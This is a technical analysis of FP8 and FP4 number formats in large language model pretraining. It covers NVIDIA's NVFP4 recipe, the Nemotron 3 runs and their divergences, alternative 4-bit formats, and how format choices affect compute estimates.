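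Tang and colleagues removed the gap by calculating the correction from unrounded attention values and the FP8 products that the backward pass uses. The 1.67-billion-parameter model then reached 1.416. If developers of larger models adopt the method, much of the attention work now done in BF16 could move to FP8, raising the share of FP8 operations in an "FP8" run.

### FP4 weights and FP4 pretraining

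DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both have 4-bit weights, but their developers introduced FP4 after pretraining. They used quantisation-aware training, which lets a model adapt to the rounding it will undergo in use.

In DeepSeek-V4, the optimiser keeps the expert weights in FP32. Training rounds them to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplications. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing as long as the scale factors within a block are not too far apart, because FP8's extra exponent bits can encode them. The model thus learns to work with 4-bit weights while the chips mostly perform 8-bit operations. Only a small component, which selects which earlier text attention uses, multiplies FP4 numbers by FP4 numbers.

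*DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips have the same peak speed when the finished model multiplies FP4 weights by FP8 activations as when both inputs are FP8. Counting these mixed operations as 8-bit, as the US export rules do, therefore matches their peak speed on current chips.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. In *BF16 when?*, an online discussion of the model, one user concluded that Moonshot AI had trained it "natively" in MXFP4. Another replied by quoting the technical report, which says that quantisation-aware training began at the supervised fine-tuning stage, after pretraining. NVIDIA's page for the model gives the same starting point. Neither statement gives the format of the pretraining run, which probably accounts for most of the operations.

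Similarly, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was trained with a mix of 4-bit and longer numbers, so, as IFP explains, its training could use NVIDIA's FP8 circuits but not the faster FP4 ones. IFP interviewed industry experts in late 2025 and found that no developer was yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. Most of the recently published frontier models had been trained on Hopper chips, which have no FP4 circuits. Google and Anthropic relied on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which did not support 4-bit training, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta had NVIDIA chips that did.

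Those interviews are now a year old. NVIDIA has since shown that FP4 pretraining is possible for large models, but OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have disclosed anything comparable. These companies rarely discuss number formats, so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence either way. For a recent closed model trained on NVIDIA chips, FP8 is the most reasonable guess, with BF16 and FP4 as alternatives.

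## What FP4 pretraining costs in model quality

FP4 pretraining reduces model quality more than FP8 pretraining does. In most published comparisons, an FP4 run ended with a loss roughly 0.6 to 2 percent above that of a run in a wider format, while the FP8 gaps were mostly 0.25 percent or less. NVIDIA's largest FP4 model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had a gap of about 0.3 percent, but NVIDIA's measurement method may understate the reduction in quality. Even these results depend on several numerical remedies, without which the loss often diverges, meaning that it rises and doesn't recover.

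### How FP4 rounding disrupts training

Outliers are one cause of the quality loss, since one large number can make many others in its block round to zero. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family that includes Ultra, reports this effect in Nano, the family's smallest model. NVFP4 rounded as many as 40 percent of the values to zero in the output layers of Nano's Mamba-2 blocks, which replace most attention layers.

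Rounding can also be biased, which harms gradients most. Errors in the same direction accumulate over many steps instead of tending to cancel out as random errors do. For example, if a gradient is 0.2 after scaling at each of 1,000 steps, ordinary rounding returns 0 every time, because the nearest FP4 values are 0 and 0.5. The rounded gradients then add up to 0 instead of 200.

Zhao and colleagues trace another bias to the uneven spacing of the FP4 values. Numbers from 1.75 to 2.5 round to 2, because the neighbouring values are 1.5 and 3. If those numbers are spread evenly, they average 2.125, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average. The same happens at 4, with twice the error. The shrinkage compounds as a signal passes through the model. If each of 100 successive multiplications weakened the signal by 0.1 percent, it would lose almost 10 percent.

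These errors may matter more as training goes on. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper, *FP4 All the Way*, which found that gradients shrink during training while the rounding noise stays about the same. Once the gradient's norm (its overall size) falls below √3 times the standard deviation of the noise, further FP4 training becomes less effective.

### The four remedies in NVIDIA's recipe

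The method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four remedies. NVIDIA's models diverged early in training without any of them.

The simplest remedy is to keep some layers in a wider format. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model has 62 blocks, and the linear layers in the first two and last eight blocks stayed in BF16, about 16 percent of the model's linear layers. The last blocks matter most. In tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training was stable with the last four blocks in BF16 but not with the first four. The last layers also tended to have larger rounding errors in their weight gradients. NVIDIA's choice for the larger model was cautious, since training remained stable with only its last four blocks in BF16.

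NVIDIA handles outliers inside a block with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads the size of one number over its neighbours. The program flips the signs of some numbers at random and then multiplies each group of 16 by a matrix whose entries are all 1/4 or −1/4. A smaller version for groups of four, with entries of 1/2 or −1/2, can turn 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4. The largest number is then half as big, and no single number determines the scale factor.

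The transform doesn't change the result of an exact multiplication. If H is the transform's matrix and A and B are the two inputs, then

(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

because H multiplied by its transpose Hᵀ gives the identity matrix. The only difference is that the program rounds AH and HᵀB to FP4 instead of A and B.

NVIDIA applies the transform only in the multiplication that computes weight gradients. In the 1.2-billion-parameter tests, using it in either of a layer's other two multiplications raised the loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because the transform moves many numbers into the middle of the FP4 range, where the spacing between representable values changes and rounding shrinks the numbers.

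The same weight can also round to different values in the forward and backward passes, because one pass groups a matrix's numbers into blocks along the rows and the other into blocks along the columns. Suppose a weight of 0.7 belongs to a row block whose largest number is 6 and a column block whose largest number is 3. With the row block's scale factor of 1, the weight rounds to 0.5. Dividing it by the column block's scale factor of 0.5 gives 1.4, which rounds to 1.5 and converts back to 0.75. The backward pass then computes the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that produced the model's output.

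Two-dimensional scaling removes this mismatch by giving each 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale factor, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Each factor then covers 256 weights instead of 16. NVIDIA accepts this coarser scaling for weights, which can adapt to it during training, but keeps the finer blocks for activations and gradients.

The last remedy, stochastic rounding, addresses biased gradients by rounding up or down at random. If x lies between neighbouring FP4 values a and b, the probability of rounding up to b is

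(x − a) / (b − a)

Stochastic rounding turns a gradient of 0.2 into 0.5 with a probability of 40 percent and into 0 otherwise, so the average result is exactly 0.2. But the average squared error is larger, at 0.06 compared with 0.04 for rounding to the nearest value. NVIDIA therefore uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. Using it for weights or activations made the small model diverge.

NVIDIA tested the remedies on the 12-billion-parameter model by removing one at a time after 3.43 trillion tokens, and the loss rose each time. Some effects did not appear in smaller models. For example, the random sign flips and the size of the Hadamard matrix made no noticeable difference at 1.2 billion parameters but affected the 12-billion-parameter model.

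### The 12-billion-parameter run

The main test of the recipe was a run on 10 trillion tokens in 2025. NVIDIA kept the learning rate constant for the first 80 percent of training, during which the validation loss in NVFP4 stayed less than 1 percent above the baseline. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent when the learning rate fell, but the final MMLU-Pro scores were almost equal.

The baseline run used FP8 rather than BF16. In NVIDIA's other experiments, FP8 losses were typically less than 0.1 percent above BF16 losses, so the FP4 run's gap to BF16 was probably closer to 1.6 percent. Analysts converting FP4 operations into BF16 equivalents should include this small correction.

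This run also did not use FP4 circuits. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, the earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding the inputs to FP4 values and multiplying them in BF16. This is a fair test of quality because the rounding errors are nearly the same as on FP4 hardware. But if a database records the format as FP4, someone estimating the run's compute from its hardware could wrongly use the FP4 peak throughput instead of the BF16 peak.

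NVIDIA closed the loss gap with the FP8 baseline by switching from FP4 to BF16 late in training, at 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to fall. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and put only about 6 percent of the run's total computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass didn't help.

That last result conflicts with *FP4 All the Way*, which reported that a more precise backward pass recovered the loss. The two teams trained different models with different recipes, so both results may be correct. But the conflict means nobody can yet say in general which FP4 operations reduce quality the most.

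### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA has since used FP4 circuits to pretrain much larger models. The largest is Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from June 2026 that was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

Training a second copy in BF16 would have been very expensive. Instead, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes three short branches. NVIDIA took the model as it stood after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16 and trained for another 74 billion tokens. It then compared the training loss with that of the NVFP4 run:

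| Start of BF16 branch | Gap over first 5 billion tokens | Gap over last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

Training became unstable at around 16 trillion tokens. When NVIDIA continued this branch, the loss diverged in both formats and the difference between them shrank towards zero, so the 0.03 percent difference is not evidence that FP4 had caught up with BF16. The other two branches are better evidence of how the formats compare.

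The branches only approximate a comparison with a full BF16 run, because each starts from weights that NVFP4 training produced. Any harm FP4 had already done affects both sides and becomes measurable only if BF16 training repairs it. A branch of 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4 percent of the full run, leaves little time for that. In the first two branches, the gap was larger at the end than at the start, which suggests that BF16's advantage might have grown with more training.

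The branches also don't cover the stage of training when the gap is likely to be largest. NVIDIA began lowering Ultra's learning rate at about 15 trillion tokens, after the first two branches. The third branch must have come from a version of the run that NVIDIA abandoned, because the final version did not diverge. None of the three therefore measured the gap while the learning rate was falling. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the gap rose by more than half during that stage, so Ultra's final gap could be well above 0.34 percent.

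Ultra's branches may capture much of the difference, because earlier FP4 training did no lasting harm to the loss in the 12-billion-parameter run. Switching that run to BF16 eventually closed the whole loss gap, but this took 1.8 trillion tokens, about 24 times as many as each branch used, and happened while the learning rate was falling.

### The two divergences

Nemotron 3 Ultra's training loss diverged twice, and only the first divergence has a known cause. The loss began to rise at around 8 trillion tokens, after NVIDIA switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the output layer's gradients to speed up communication between GPUs. Ultra has two extra modules that learn to predict tokens further ahead, and their errors count for only 5 percent each in training. Their small gradients disappeared when added to much larger ones in BF16. Near 1, for example, BF16 numbers are at least 0.0039 apart,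 so adding 0.001 to 1 changes nothing.

The loss of one of these modules spiked before the main training loss rose. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and returned to FP32 for the sums, and training became stable again. The failure came from the precision of the sums rather than from FP4, so a run labeled "FP4" can fail because of additions that are a tiny part of its operations.

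The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens, and switching everything to BF16 did not stop it. NVIDIA found that returning to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate from there avoided the problem. It then shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens in total.

NVIDIA found two warning signs but could not establish that either was the cause. Activations in the early layers began to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked sharply at about 11 trillion. The model also distributed tokens among its experts less and less evenly. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, the busiest expert received almost 5 times the average number of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens.

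Switching to BF16 did not fix the second divergence, but FP4 could still have caused it. By then the model had trained on 16 trillion tokens, mostly in FP4, which could have left the weights in a state that no format could fix. NVIDIA trained the smaller Nemotron 3 Super with the same recipe for 25 trillion tokens and reported stable training. FP4 alone is therefore not enough to cause such a failure, though it might contribute to one in a larger model. Only a full BF16 run of Ultra could settle whether it did here.

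Divergences also add compute that an estimate based on Ultra's 20 trillion training tokens omits. Rolling back from 16 to 15 trillion tokens discarded training equal to about 5 percent of that total, and the first rollback discarded more.

### Experiments outside NVIDIA's large runs

Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss gap by changing the format itself, mostly using smaller models and shorter runs. The table gives the main results. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a format from Huawei, and *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca) tests a different type of scale factor.

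| Source and format | Model | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, UFP4 | 1.5B dense | not stated | BF16 | 0.97% |
| Zhao and colleagues, UFP4 | 7.9B mixture-of-experts | not stated | BF16 | 1.85% |
| Zhao and colleagues, UFP4 | 124B mixture-of-experts | not stated | BF16 | 1.39% |
| Taghian and colleagues, HiFloat4 | 1B dense | 50 billion | BF16 | 1.25% |
| Taghian and colleagues, HiFloat4 | 8B dense | 50 billion | BF16 | 0.85% |
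| Taghian and colleagues, HiFloat4 | 30B mixture-of-experts | 50 billion | BF16 | 0.88% |
| Ding and colleagues, NVFP4 | 3B dense | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| Hu, Luschi and Balanca, UE5M3 | 8B hybrid | 189 billion | NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe | Lower loss than baseline |

UFP4 replaces the usual FP4 values with evenly spaced ones, which removes the shrinkage that Zhao and colleagues identified. This let them use the Hadamard transform in all three of a layer's multiplications. Their best recipe with the usual values gave gaps of 1.26, 2.36 and 1.73 percent on the same three models, and UFP4 reduced each by about a fifth. They argue that chip makers should support evenly spaced formats for training, because current FP4 hardware from NVIDIA and AMD centres on the usual values.

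HiFloat4 also uses evenly spaced values. It divides numbers into blocks of 64, with one main scale factor for the block and small corrections for groups of eight and four. At 4.5 bits per number, it takes the same space as NVFP4. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss gap was 0.99 percent for NVFP4 and 0.85 percent for HiFloat4, though Taghian and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could be due to chance.

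The formats differed more in the remedies they required. On the 1-billion-parameter model, HiFloat4 trained with a gap of 1.55 percent without any remedy, while NVFP4 diverged unless it had a whole-matrix scale factor, which NVIDIA treats as part of the format. Stochastic rounding helped NVFP4 slightly but made HiFloat4 much worse. A recipe that works for one 4-bit format can therefore fail for another, and a discount measured for NVFP4 shouldn't be applied to every run labeled "FP4".

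UE5M3 changes only the scale factors. In NVFP4, these are never negative, so their sign bit is always zero. Hu, Luschi and Balanca use this bit to extend the exponent, which raises the largest possible factor from 448 to 61,440. A matrix's largest number can then grow about 137-fold before the factors overflow, so the program needs to measure that number only every 50 steps. Their recipe omits the Hadamard transform and the BF16 layers at the end, yet in a comparison with one run per configuration, it finished with lower training and validation loss than NVIDIA's.

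Ding and colleagues split each weight matrix into a small BF16 part, which captures its most important directions, and a remainder in NVFP4. On a model with about 1 billion parameters, this reduced the gap in loss with the BF16 baseline from 1.40 to 0.61 percent. The improvement is partly due to extra parameters, because the BF16 parts add 4 percent to the parameter count. Adding similar parts to the BF16 baseline also lowered its loss, and the gap with that stronger baseline is 0.85 percent.

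Ding and colleagues also stored the optimiser's statistics in 4 bits and did part of the attention arithmetic in NVFP4. Their 3-billion-parameter run therefore used FP4 more widely than NVIDIA's runs, but it simulated the format, as did the runs of Taghian and colleagues and the UE5M3 run.

### Whether the gap shrinks with scale

NVIDIA argues that larger models lose less quality from FP4. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a gap to BF16 of just under 1 percent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6 percent for one with 8 billion. Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters, appears to continue the trend with a gap of 0.33 to 0.34 percent. Results from Taghian and colleagues also suggest that larger models lose less, as does a sweep over small models by Zhao and colleagues.

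Each comparison has another possible explanation. Taghian and colleagues trained every model on 50 billion tokens, which is about 50 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model was therefore at an earlier stage in training, when FP4 may do less harm. For Ultra, the BF16 branches may have been too short to show the full gap.

NVIDIA's results also show how much the recipe and the architecture matter. After 1 trillion tokens, its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, had a gap of about 1.5 percent, while the mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters had a gap of less than 0.6 percent. This difference, about 0.9 percentage points, is larger than the entire decline NVIDIA attributes to scaling from 3 to 8 billion active parameters.

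The gap didn't shrink steadily with model size in the three long runs by Zhao and colleagues either. It was smallest for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and largest, at 1.85 percent, for the 7.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It fell only to 1.39 percent for a mixture-of-experts model almost 16 times as large.

The evidence suggests that the percentage gap does not grow with model size and may well shrink. It is much less clear whether longer training widens it. A given gap is equivalent to a larger share of the compute in a larger run, so a slow decline in the gap would not keep that share from growing.

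### Whether benchmarks hide the damage

Benchmark scores suggest a smaller cost than the loss does. These are the average scores of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model in each category of tests:

| Category | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 | +0.83 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 | +0.68 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 | +2.31 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 | −2.85 |
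| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 | −0.54 |

The five differences average +0.09 points, so the table shows no overall sign that NVFP4 made the model worse. The drop in the coding score could be real, but NVIDIA suspects it is noise because the score on one of the two coding tests fell at the last checkpoint.

Tests this noisy can't detect the effect of a 1 percent loss gap, so they can hide a real drop in quality. Taghian and colleagues found that every FP4 format made every model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 5 points above BF16 to 7 points below it.

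*Nemotron 3 Super* offers a stronger argument that the gap is harmless. At 19 trillion tokens, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model from NVFP4 to MXFP8 and trained it to 20.6 trillion. Its loss was lower than the NVFP4 run's, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens of the main run. Comparing two continuations of the same model removes some of the noise, but the test covers only one model and ended before the learning rate had fallen far.

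Part of the discrepancy between loss and benchmark results may come from how NVIDIA measured them. The training loss of an FP4 run includes rounding errors from the forward pass, but NVIDIA ran the benchmarks in BF16, which removes those errors. In Ultra's branches, most of the final gap was already present on average over the first 5 billion tokens in BF16, or about 200 weight updates, which suggests that the rounding errors matter. FP4 training may therefore produce better weights than its training loss implies. If so, a discount based on that loss is too large for a model that will run in BF16.

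FP4 affects a model in ways that neither measure captures. In Nemotron 3 Super, the weight gradients of 7 percent of the parameters were exactly zero by the end of pretraining. NVIDIA investigated this with the smaller Nano model and found about three times as many zero gradients after 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4 as in BF16. One cause was two-dimensional scaling, because some of the 16 × 16 squares contained both large and very small weights, and the small ones rounded to zero. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained model back to BF16, the number of zero gradients returned to normal.

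Hu, Luschi and Balanca also found that in four of the last layers of their UE5M3 model, the largest activation on a sample text was 48,384, compared with 1,408 in the BF16 model. Such differences might be harmless, but they might also make a model harder to train further or to compress for use, and ordinary benchmarks would not detect that in advance.

### Training without higher-precision layers

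NVIDIA's training diverged when every ordinary layer used NVFP4. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* reports that the 8-billion-parameter recipes of Agrusa and colleagues likewise still needed BF16 in the last layers over long runs. But Taghian and colleagues used FP4 in every ordinary layer except the embedding and output layers, and NVFP4 still finished within about 1 percent of BF16 on their two larger models. The UE5M3 run also used FP4 in all 112 eligible layers.

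The length of the runs could explain the disagreement. The runs that succeeded without BF16 layers used 50 to 189 billion tokens, while NVIDIA trained for at least 1 trillion and Agrusa and colleagues for up to 1 trillion. Taghian and colleagues caution that their runs of 50 billion tokens can't show how training behaves over much longer ones. The UE5M3 result is the most relevant to NVIDIA's recipe because it used a model from the same family, but showing that the BF16 layers are unnecessary would require a run several times as long.

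Keeping some layers in BF16 reduces the share of an "FP4" run's computation that is done in FP4. Taghian and colleagues calculate that the layers they converted to FP4 account for 77 percent of the computation in their 8-billion-parameter model. If a developer kept 16 percent of those layers in BF16, as NVIDIA did in its 12-billion-parameter model, the FP4 share would fall to about 65 percent.

When a run keeps some operations in BF16, the discount for each FP4 operation is larger than the run's average discount. Suppose a loss gap makes a whole run worth 76 percent of its operation count. If 35 percent of the operations were in BF16 and count in full, each FP4 operation is worth only about 63 percent of a BF16 operation, since 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.63 ≈ 0.76. Applying the run's average discount to a future model trained entirely in FP4 would therefore overestimate its effective compute, unless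 a better recipe had reduced the quality loss.
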